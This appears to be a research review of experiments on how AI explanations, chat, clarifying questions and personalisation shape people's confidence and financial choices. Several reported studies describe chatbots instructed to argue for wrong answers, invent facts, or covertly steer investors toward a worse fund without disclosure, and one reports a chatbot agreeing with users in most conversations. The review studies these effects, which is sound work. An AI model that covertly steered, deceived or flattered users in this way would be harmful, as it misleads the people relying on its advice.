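Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of explanations by comparing answers with and without them. They showed 308 US adults answers from a fictional AI called Theta to eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants then gave their own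 answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.

| What came with Theta's answer | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong | Gave Theta's answer when it was right | Gave Theta's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.55 | 4.92 | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 5.26 | 5.47 | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 5.50 | 5.43 | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 5.83 | 5.61 | 80% | 77% |

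Explanations made people more confident both when Theta was right and when it was wrong. They also made people more likely to give Theta's answer, though the increase was larger when it was right (11 percentage points) than when it was wrong (5 points). The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's mistakes tended to sound plausible, and people followed them unusually often even without an explanation.

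People also rated how well each answer was justified. With an explanation, wrong answers scored 5.51 out of 7 and right answers 5.52, so there was no sign in the ratings that people could tell a sound justification from an unsound one. The researchers produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, but they report that its ordinary explanations were similar.

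Despite these results, people may still be better off with explanations. If the same percentages held for an AI that was right nine times out of ten, people would get about 63% of questions right with bare answers and 72% with explanations, even though the explanations would lead them to follow slightly more of the AI's errors. But a better average wouldn't help a saver who has a single large decision to make and gets wrong advice from the chatbot.

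Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation. This fits Nguyen's account of clarity as a signal to stop thinking, although people who get no explanation also have more reason to ask "why?"

Sources on their own, by contrast, reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%, even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so reading the sources may not account for the whole difference. The links in this experiment were genuine, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't always count on.

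Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but they still did so 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

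### Whether the content of the explanation matters

If an irrelevant explanation raised confidence as much as a relevant one, readers would evidently be responding to the presence of text rather than to the argument. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1) as raters instead of people, so its results only hint at how human readers would respond. The raters saw forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, judged how far off each forecast was, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

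When the raters were wrong, their average confidence was 3.46 if they had seen only the forecast and the basic data, and 3.90 if they had also seen a written explanation and some statistics. Most of the increase came from the statistics, which showed how accurate the forecasts usually were and what had driven each one. Across all judgments, right and wrong, the statistics alone raised average confidence from 3.33 to 3.81. Adding the explanation raised it to 3.92, but that further increase could have been due to chance.

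In a second test, some raters got an explanation that the AI had written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with the mismatched one and 3.95 with the right one, while accuracy hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. The averages fit this, but the difference between no explanation and a mismatched one was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .051).

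The researchers made some forecasts unreliable by corrupting the past consumption figures behind them. In their clearest result, raters spotted 30% of these forecasts when given no explanation and 15% when given one. The explanations correctly described how each forecast followed from the figures, which made forecasts based on corrupted data look reasonable. Similarly, the pension saver's chatbot reasoned correctly from an incomplete account of her finances.

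Explanations did not clearly improve accuracy on any of the study's five tasks. Lukassen and colleagues cite a similar finding about people, made before chatbots were widely used. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and AI.

### Evidence against the claim

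In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found no substantial effect of explanations on calibration. They had 320 people use a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length, which largely rules out length as a reason for differences between them.

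Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups either. But people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. Further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations didn't lead people to follow the AI even more often, perhaps because people found them overdone.

The calibration result is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems. The researchers tested whether people were more often right when they were more confident, which is closer to what earlier sections called discrimination. If an explanation had made everyone one point more confident about everything, this test would not have detected it. The result is therefore compatible with the finding of Steyvers and colleagues, whose readers became more confident with longer answers while their discrimination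 stayed about the same. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) provides a hint of such a general rise, since people checking claims generally grew more confident after reading AI text in any of several rhetorical styles. The researchers caution that their measurements show the direction of the changes but are not stable estimates of their size.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result against the claim. 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight statements, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got a single sentence restating the verdict and the AI's certainty. Average confidence was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 out of 7, and the differences were well within chance (F(2, 205) = 0.428, p = .652).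 The groups also did not differ reliably in how often they followed wrong verdicts.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports the same result. Sun was one of the researchers on the study and reprints it as a chapter of the thesis, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers compared | Could people check the answer? | Effect on confidence |
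|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Long, short and no explanation | Hardly, as few knew the subjects | Rose with length |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and bare answer | Only when there were sources | Rose, but less with sources |
| Si and colleagues | Explanation and Wikipedia passages | Yes, with the passages | Lower with the explanation |
| Marusich and colleagues | Explanation and prediction alone | Partly, from a table of facts | No clear change in how well it tracked accuracy |
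| Warren and colleagues | Explanation and restated verdict | Yes, from documents on the screen | None found |

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that some people could check the AI's answer and others couldn't. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, everyone could open two documents next to the AI's verdict. 64% opened both for every claim, and only three people never opened any. People who could read the evidence had less need to judge the AI by how well it wrote.

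The experiment by Kim and colleagues supports this, because the same people saw answers with and without sources. Without sources, an explanation raised confidence by 0.71 points when the AI was right and 0.55 when it was wrong. With sources, the increases were 0.33 and 0.18. So an explanation added less than half as much confidence when people could check sources, or at least see that they existed. But confidence was already higher with sources, which left less room for it to rise.

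Even in the study by Warren and colleagues, explanations made people less likely to open every document. Of those who got only the restated verdict, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. The groups with explanations were still just as confident. Skipping documents did them no measurable harm, perhaps because the explanations referred closely to the documents, but it could matter more if an explanation left out the important part.

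The effect of an explanation also depends on what the comparison group saw. Theta's bare answers gave people almost no information to judge them by, so almost any explanation was likely to make people feel better informed. The comparison group in the study by Warren and colleagues saw how certain the AI was, which could be as low as 31%. People in all three groups used this figure, accepting 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. An explanation may add little confidence when people already have a certainty figure to rely on.

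The studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues estimated whether the AI was right. In the study by Warren and colleagues, people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, then said how sure they were of that choice. Someone who scored 7 might have been certain that the AI could not be trusted, so a high score does not necessarily indicate an illusion of clarity. A saver could, for example, be very sure that she should get a second opinion.

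Feedback may have mattered too. Marusich and colleagues told people after each of 20 choices whether they had been right, which gave them some chance to notice that a convincing explanation could accompany a wrong prediction. Investors rarely get feedback this quick or clear, so the experiment may underestimate how much explanations would mislead them.

None of these experiments fully separates length from content for human readers. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, long answers also contained more reasons than short ones, and the explanations Marusich and colleagues compared were all about equally long. Warren and colleagues did find that extra length doesn't always raise confidence, since explanations of several sentences left people no surer than a single sentence did. A direct test would give people the same financial recommendation with the same reasons, but pad some of the answers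 with sentences that add nothing.

### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots can now show a *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text that the model generates before its final answer. A trace can be much longer than an ordinary explanation, and it looks like a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

Researchers have varied the parts of a trace separately. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) showed some people the whole trace and others a summary of it, along with the answers. Half of the answers were wrong. This comes closer to isolating length, because a good summary keeps the main argument and drops most of the words. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varied whether the steps were sound and how confident their tone was. The flaws included gaps, contradictions and invented facts. The chatbot's answers to the pension saver had a gap, which is probably the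 hardest of the three to notice because there is no false sentence to find.

People can find a reasoning trace convincing without understanding it, so ratings of trust reveal little about whether they have followed it. In the online experiment in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), people checked answers from the model Llama 3.3 with either a standard trace or one redesigned for users. When they thought an answer was wrong, they had to point to the step where the error occurred. Doing this correctly is more demanding than rating trust because it requires understanding at least part of the argument.

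### Feeling that one understands an AI

Most of these experiments measured people's confidence but not their feeling of understanding, the first link in the chain. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) tested whether the illusion of explanatory depth extends to explanations of AI systems. People without technical training saw how much each piece of information had raised or lowered individual predictions, and had to work out from these examples how the AI behaved in general. They felt they understood it, but rated their understanding lower after the researchers tested them.

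Understanding an AI system is different from understanding its advice. A saver can judge whether to put her bonus in her pension without knowing how a chatbot works. But the method would be easy to apply to advice, because she could rate her understanding of the advice before and after answering "what if" questions about it.

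## Controlled experiments on back-and-forth conversation with AI

In a conversation, the user reads more words than in a written explanation, spread over several turns. The assistant can also tailor its answers to what she has told it, and it may start agreeing with her. Any of these differences could make her more confident in a decision, so researchers need careful comparisons to find out which ones do.

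### The same explanations in a display and in a chat

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest comparison of chat with text ("XAI" means explainable AI). In the study, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each, such as income and credit history. People first decided alone, then saw an AI's prediction and decided again, with a small bonus for each right answer. The AI was right about seven of the ten applicants.

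One group saw only the AI's prediction. Another could also open a tabbed display with five kinds of explanation, such as which facts had most influenced the prediction. Two groups got the same kinds of explanation by clicking on questions in a scripted chatbot, and one of these chatbots also steered people towards the facts they had said they relied on. A final group could type anything to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and drew on the same explanations.

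| What came with the AI's prediction | Final accuracy | Switched to the right answer when the AI was right | Kept the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Display | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Explanations in any format made people much less likely to keep a right answer when the AI disagreed. Presenting the explanations in a scripted chat instead of the display did not reliably change people's trust, confidence, reliance or sense of understanding. The paper's abstract reports better understanding and higher trust with the chat, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

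The GPT-4 chatbot did more harm. Its users kept a right answer only 11% of the time, reliably less often than people with the display. They also did worst on the study's test of understanding, which compared the three facts each person relied on with the ones that most influenced the AI. The test is rough, because someone can understand which facts influenced the AI and still prefer others. The researchers also recruited the GPT-4 group later than the others, so its members may have differed in other ways.

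Every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by copying the AI every time. The GPT-4 group was no more accurate than the people with the display, although it spent an average of 62 minutes on the study compared with their 34.

He and colleagues suggest that the over-reliance came from an illusion of explanatory depth. They inferred this from people's choices, not by having people explain the AI's reasoning and then re-rate their understanding. How much people felt the explanations had improved their understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.05), while their score on the test of understanding was a reasonable one (0.33). People who scored higher on either measure also tended to follow the AI more often when it was wrong.

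### When the assistant argues for a wrong answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that tried to win an argument, whereas those in the loan experiment explained a prediction. In four experiments, people answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question asked whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. People then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend and allowed it to make things up.

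In the third experiment, the last question for each of the 420 students was the one they had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence. Some students discussed it with a chatbot (GPT-4.5) that always argued for the wrong answer, while others saw only a one-line hint that gave the wrong answer as the correct one. After a conversation, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after a hint.

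Conversation was therefore far more persuasive than a bare assertion. But the hint contained no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether a conversation persuades people more than a single well-written paragraph would.

Across both groups, the students' average confidence in their answers to this question fell from 95% to 81%, although such dialogues are claimed to raise confidence. Their accuracy fell much further, from 100% to 71%, which left them overconfident by at least 10 points.

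People who started out unsure did become more confident. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last question was one of those they had been least sure about. The chatbot always argued against the student's answer, so it was right about half the time. Average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. On this confidence scale, 0% meant a pure guess between two options, which is right half the time, so 21% is not as low as it looks. This pattern fits the claim, and the students' situation was probably closer to that of savers, who tend to ask a chatbot about things they don't already know.

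Students learned to distrust a bad adviser if they found out the right answer after each question. In the third experiment's conversations, only 21% of these students followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row, compared with 67% for one that had been right four times. Without this feedback, 48% followed the chatbot that had always been wrong and 38% the one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. People who take financial advice usually don't get such clear feedback, because the results come late and depend partly on luck.

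The experiments also suggest that conversation can help people tell good advice from bad. On the earlier questions of the third experiment, students without feedback came to agree with the chatbot in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%, so students who saw only hints showed no sign of telling the two apart. A false answer is harder to defend when someone can ask questions. Across the experiments, the chatbots openly gave up in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of 1,467 where they defended a right one.

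But people needed some knowledge to benefit. Jones and colleagues pooled the cases in which the chatbot's track record gave no clue about whether it was right. Among people who had been 90% confident, chatbots were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Among people who had been 50% confident, the advantage was about 1 point. The pension saver had never thought about the lower allowance, so she would have found little to object to.

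These chatbots were set up to mislead people, as ordinary assistants rarely are, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. The results are better evidence of how much a conversation can mislead people than of how often that happens.

### Clarifying questions and the feeling of being understood

Besides explaining, assistants increasingly ask *clarifying questions* about the user's needs before they answer. The pension saver's chatbot should have asked one. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested whether asking more of these questions has drawbacks.

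Their reasoning starts from *conversational grounding*, the process by which people establish that they understand one another well enough for their present purpose. For example, a shop assistant asks whether you will fit a new lock yourself, you say yes, and she shows you a lock for home fitting. You both move on because her suggestion is evidence that she understood you, but it is not evidence that the lock will fit your door. The researchers suspected that users might overlook this difference and check an answer less carefully once the AI assistant had shown that it understood them.

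In one experiment, 180 people each faced three everyday decisions, such as buying a car or choosing a flat. Each decision had three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. The assistant answered half of the people straight away, while it first asked the others two questions about their preferences and then followed those preferences in its answer. Everyone got one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them. In one case, the user needed a smart lock within a week and said she wanted to install it herself. The assistant recommended a lock she could install herself, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

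| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using a correct answer (0–100) | 70 | 78 |
| Confidence in using a flawed answer (0–100) | 57 | 63 |
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| "Understood what mattered to me" (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

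People who answered questions felt better understood, spent less time checking and accepted more answers, including flawed ones. They were also more confident in flawed answers on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The two groups' ratings of general trust in the assistant did not reliably differ, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in behaviour.

The questions made people more willing to accept both correct and flawed answers, as did the longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested. They did not make people worse at telling good answers from bad. People accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than flawed ones without the questions, and 24 points more often with them.

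People whom the assistant asked questions accepted more flawed answers than the group without questions, mainly when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, as with the late lock. They accepted those answers 60% of the time. When the error was in the part the assistant had not asked about, they accepted the answer 43% of the time, close to the 39% in the group without questions. They were also less likely to point out an error next to a question (23%) than one elsewhere (37%).

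Feeling understood may not be the whole explanation, because the questions also changed the answers. After a question, the relevant paragraph matched the person's stated preference, whereas without one the researchers' program chose a preference at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the exchange itself from the effect of a better-fitting answer, and think both probably contributed.

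The study also held the number of flawed answers constant, although the main reason for an assistant to ask questions is to reduce it. At the acceptance rates in this experiment, an assistant would need to give a quarter fewer flawed answers for users to accept no more of them than before. Good questions could easily achieve that. Asking the pension saver whether she had ever taken money out of a pension would have exposed the problem, but asking whether she would rather pay in the bonus at once or in instalments would not, and might have persuaded her that the chatbot had thought the contribution through.

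### Arguments tailored to the user's life

A chatbot can also use personal details to make its case without improving the advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested this with 240 people, who ranked three real but anonymised pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discussed them with a chatbot and ranked them again. The researchers chose the stocks so that any order was defensible. (The next section covers conversations about investments with a known better choice.)

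The chatbot defended one of the six possible rankings of the stocks. Every conversation followed the same six steps, from announcing the ranking, through comparing the stocks in pairs, to summing up. For some people, the chatbot matched its manner of speaking to their personality, and for others it tied its arguments to their age, job, income, household and values. The rest got both kinds of personalisation or neither.

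When the chatbot tied its arguments to people's lives, 59% of them changed their ranking, up from 35%, and the changes tended to be towards the chatbot's ranking. People in this group reported being more influenced, but they did not rate the chatbot as reliably more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. Matching people's personality did not reliably change their rankings.

The researchers assigned the six rankings in rotation, regardless of who the person was, so the chatbot could present any order of the three stocks as suited to someone's age and income. A saver who hears that a fund suits "someone at your stage of life" may think the chatbot chose it for her, when it could have said much the same about another fund. However, because every ranking was defensible, the experiment can't show that people ended up with worse investments.

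Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that personal details can also weaken an argument. In their experiment, 407 people in Britain read that experts had recommended a risk budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. After deciding whether to approve the budget, they talked to a chatbot that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. The chatbot used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them through analogies with their job, studies or hobbies, and for some it added greetings, praise and emojis.

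The plain version reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only tailoring or only warmth weakened the effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between the versions. The scenario had no right answer, so these changes of mind were not necessarily mistakes.

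The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of personal detail. Income and age are relevant to an investment decision, but a hobby is irrelevant to a flood barrier. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments with irrelevant material. If so, financial chatbots have an unusual advantage in persuading customers, because many facts about a customer's life seem relevant to her money.

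### Highly rated advice that changed nothing

People can also admire a chatbot's advice without acting differently. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants. Decision-makers made a binding choice about how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

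The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers, and gave facts and reasons much more often. People rated it as far more trustworthy and convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet average donations were £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

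One likely reason is that the two kinds of adviser gave similar recommendations. When they suggested an amount, the chatbot averaged about £37 and people about £36. The chatbot seems to have adapted to its users, because when the researchers put the decision to it directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. It also endorsed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

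There is no right amount to give to charity, so Maier and colleagues could not test whether the advice made decisions better or worse. Unchanged donations also do not rule out an illusion of clarity. Someone who planned to give £20 and heard that this was a thoughtful choice might still give £20, but feel more certain about it.

Other experiments found the opposite gap between ratings and behaviour. In the stock experiment, personal arguments changed people's rankings without improving their opinion of the chatbot. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who had seen the chatbot get four answers wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still let it change their answer to a question they were unsure about. A bank that monitored its assistant only through customer ratings could therefore overestimate the assistant's influence or miss it.

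### Turns, words and agreement

These studies isolate personalisation better than any other feature of conversation, because two of them varied it while keeping the chatbot's case the same. None of them randomly assigned people to shorter or longer conversations, which is a serious gap in the evidence for a claim about long dialogues.

Jones and colleagues checked whether longer conversations were more persuasive. In their second experiment, the chatbot was slightly less successful in longer conversations, and in the third and fourth there was no clear relationship. This doesn't show that extra turns have no effect, because users could end a conversation early and those who disagreed may have kept arguing. The conversations were also short, averaging about six messages. A saver who spends an evening discussing her pension might react differently, particularly if she builds up her own case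 as she talks, as Heath and Gonzalez suggest people do when they discuss decisions with each other.

No study isolated the number of words either. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues came closest, by comparing GPT-5 with human persuaders. Both kinds of conversation ran to about six messages in total, but GPT-5's messages were roughly four times as long. GPT-5 won people over, or kept them on its side, in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for the humans. It also used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, against 13% for the humans, so better arguments may explain its higher success rate. Length can't explain the effect of clarifying questions, because Zheng and colleagues kept all the answers at about 200 words.

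The experiments by Jones and colleagues partly tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people's confidence. On the first four questions in each experiment, the chatbot usually agreed with the person on two and disagreed on two. In the third experiment's conversations, disagreement moved confidence towards the chatbot's answer by an average of 53 points on the study's scale. When the chatbot agreed, people's confidence in the shared answer fell by 8 points. These students had started out 87% confident on average, which left little room for an increase. Agreement might do more to raise the confidence of a saver who is still undecided.

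## Investment experiments in which one choice was known to be better

To find out whether a conversation leads investors into mistakes, researchers need a task with a right answer, which Rahman and colleagues' stock-ranking task lacked. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had a financial expert decide which stocks suited a particular client. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used a stricter standard, a choice between two funds, one of which always paid out less.

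### Advice that has to fit the client

Takayanagi and colleagues recruited 64 people from their university who were interested in investing. Each participant played a client described in a text of 150 to 200 words. One client wanted growth and liked healthcare companies, one wanted steady dividends, and one looked for undervalued companies and could tolerate large price swings. Each text contained three investment preferences but did not list them, so participants had to work out what the client wanted.

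The chatbot first asked about the participant's preferences, which typically took about five minutes. A language model then summarised the answers as a client profile. Next, the participant discussed four stocks with the chatbot in separate conversations, which averaged about 18 turns each, and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in them. The chatbot had each company's share prices, a description of its business and a transcript of a recent call with investors. It was meant to inform the participant without promoting any stock.

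The expert had given each stock one point for every client preference it met, which produced a correct ranking for each client. The researchers measured how closely participants' rankings matched it with Spearman's rank correlation. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. For four stocks without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 10

where d is the difference between a stock's place in the two rankings. Someone who swaps the top two stocks scores 0.8, and someone who drops the best stock to third place scores 0.4.

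Each participant tried two versions of the chatbot. Some compared a version that had the client profile with one that didn't. The others compared two versions that both had the profile but differed in personality. After exclusions, 60 people remained.

| Version of the chatbot | All clients | It had learned most of the preferences | It had missed most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No client profile | 0.110 | – | – |
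| Client profile | 0.310 | 0.481 | −0.228 |
| Client profile, extroverted | 0.122 | 0.243 | −0.286 |
| Client profile, conscientious | 0.260 | 0.365 | −0.025 |

Without a profile, the chatbot helped little, even after four long conversations. With an accurate profile, agreement with the expert rose to 0.481, a statistically significant increase. When the chatbot had misunderstood the client, the rankings were on average slightly closer to the reverse of the expert's ranking than to the ranking itself. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a chatbot with the wrong profile actively steers people towards unsuitable stocks.

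However, the chatbot's mistakes may not fully explain the negative score. It identified about 80% of the preferences of the growth and income clients, close to the human expert who did the same interviews, but only 53% for the risk-taking client, compared with the expert's 89%. It sometimes made up preferences, but some participants also confused growth stocks with value stocks or gave contradictory answers, such as asking for companies that sell non-essential goods while rejecting companies whose sales rise and fall with the economy. People who misread their client would probably have ranked the stocks badly with any adviser. The group was also tiny. The published averages imply that the chatbot had missed most of the preferences for only about seven of the 29 people who used the version with a profile and no added personality.

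### Ratings that did not follow the quality of the advice

Participants also rated each version from 1 to 7 on seven statements about trust, usefulness and satisfaction. Their ratings of the chatbot with a profile and the one without reliably differed on only one statement, about whether it provided the financial knowledge they needed (5.97 with the profile and 5.52 without).

The most surprising rating was for "The advisor understands my needs", where the version with a profile scored 5.72 and the one without scored 5.76. Both versions had asked about the client's preferences beforehand, but only the one with a profile could use the answers when it discussed the stocks. Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions make people feel understood. Here, people seem to have felt just as well understood when the chatbot no longer had their answers, although some may have repeated their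 preferences in the later conversations.

The comparison of personalities is more relevant to the illusion of clarity. The extroverted chatbot used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and tended to skip over serious drawbacks. The conscientious one gave a more balanced picture. Seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted chatbot as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident.

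Participants were more willing to use the extroverted chatbot in future (5.46 against 4.89, p = .005), although their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to it (0.122 against 0.260). Those for whom both chatbots had learned at least half of the preferences also felt happier relying on the extroverted one. Takayanagi and colleagues do not report that the difference in rankings was statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that people preferred an adviser that was no better and may have been worse.

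These results may not apply to current chatbots. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a newer model would probably detect more of the clients' contradictions. Participants also earned £10 an hour whatever they chose, and were investing for an imaginary person.

The questionnaire measured trust in the adviser rather than confidence in the decision, which is a bigger problem for testing the claim. The study also can't show the effect of conversation length, because the conversations were long in every version.

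### Two funds, one of them always worse

Greubel and colleagues designed an experiment in which the better choice could be calculated, so they did not need an expert's opinion. They ran it online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants. Of these, 2,300 were investors, and the rest played human advisers or represented a bank.

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They decided how much of it to put into an index fund every period, from 15 to 100 units, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. Only then did they see the exact fees of the two funds on offer:

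- Fund A charged a commission of 2 units on each purchase and a management fee of 9% of the final value.
- Fund B charged a commission of 6 units on each purchase and a management fee of 3% of the final value.

Both funds tracked the same invented index, which rose by 30% in a period with a probability of 70% and otherwise fell by 10%. If an investor puts in x units per period, the commission comes off each purchase, the remainder grows with the index, and the management fee comes off at the end. Growth multiplies the value of both funds by the same number, so it can't affect which one pays more. The final payout is proportional to

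(x − commission) × (1 − management fee)

| Invested per period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

The two funds pay the same when x is about 66.7, so fund A is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units and fund B for anyone who invests 67 or more. In each case the other fund is a dominated choice, so a cautious investor and a risk-seeking one should choose the same fund if they invest the same amount.

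Investors could have checked this by adding the commission, as a percentage of x, to the management fee. With these particular fees, the fund with the lower total is always the better one. At 45 units, fund A costs 4.4% plus 9%, or 13.4%, and fund B costs 13.3% plus 3%, or 16.3%.

### What the chatbot did to people's choices

Some investors chose without advice. Others had to send between one and ten messages to a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini. The chatbot had access to the amount the investor was putting in and what both funds charged. The researchers randomly assigned it to steer the investor subtly towards fund A or fund B. They told it never to reveal this and gave it no arguments to use.

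When the researchers simply asked the same model which fund was better for each of 1,000 investment amounts, it was right 99% of the time. Any bad advice therefore came from the instructions rather than a lack of ability.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the percentages for those with an adviser.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
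|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same chatbot could prevent many mistakes or cause even more. When it promoted the worse fund, nearly two-thirds of investors chose it, compared with just over a third of those who received no advice.

This is the strongest evidence so far that people act on wrong advice, the last link in the chain. The earlier experiments on explanations mostly used questions that people couldn't answer themselves. Here, investors had all the figures they needed and could have worked out the better choice with a calculator. Being able to check an answer in principle evidently doesn't protect people who don't know which calculation to do, or don't bother.

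They had little reason to bother, because the stakes were tiny. One unit invested each period grows, on average, to about 11 units by the end. For someone who invests 100 units per period, the difference of 2.00 between the funds therefore comes to about 22 units, or 6p. For someone who invests 45, it is about 4p. If a mistake would cost them thousands of pounds, people might do the sum or ask for a second opinion. But Greubel and colleagues cite several studies in which real investors chose funds with higher fees although cheaper ones offered essentially the same investments.

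### Human advisers and the bank's interest

The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the researchers assigned them to promote. Advisers without financial training moved investors toward both the better and the worse fund, but less than the chatbot did. The share of investors choosing the better fund was 31 percentage points higher when these advisers promoted it than when they promoted the other fund, compared with 53 points for the chatbot and 55 for the bank's chatbot.

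Professional advisers came much closer to the chatbots in persuasiveness. When both promoted the worse fund, the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. When both promoted the better fund, the chatbots did somewhat better, but the evidence was weak (significant only at the 10% level). Only 200 investors talked to a professional, too few to establish that AI is more persuasive than a trained adviser. Maier and colleagues found no difference in influence between a chatbot and ordinary people, but their advisers were not assigned a side to argue for.

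Telling investors about a conflict of interest made no measurable difference. In the version with the bank's chatbot, another participant represented the bank, and investors knew that this person's bonus depended on which fund they chose. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make investors more sceptical, but the bank's chatbot was about as persuasive as the neutral one in both directions.

However, the disclosure was vague, and investors did not know how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. An investor who took the warning seriously still couldn't tell whether to distrust a recommendation of fund A or of fund B, and could only have used the warning as a reason to do the calculation. More specific disclosure may work better. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), "Sponsored" labels on products did not make shoppers realize that a chatbot was trying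 to persuade them, but in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), showing people the chatbot's instructions reduced its influence.

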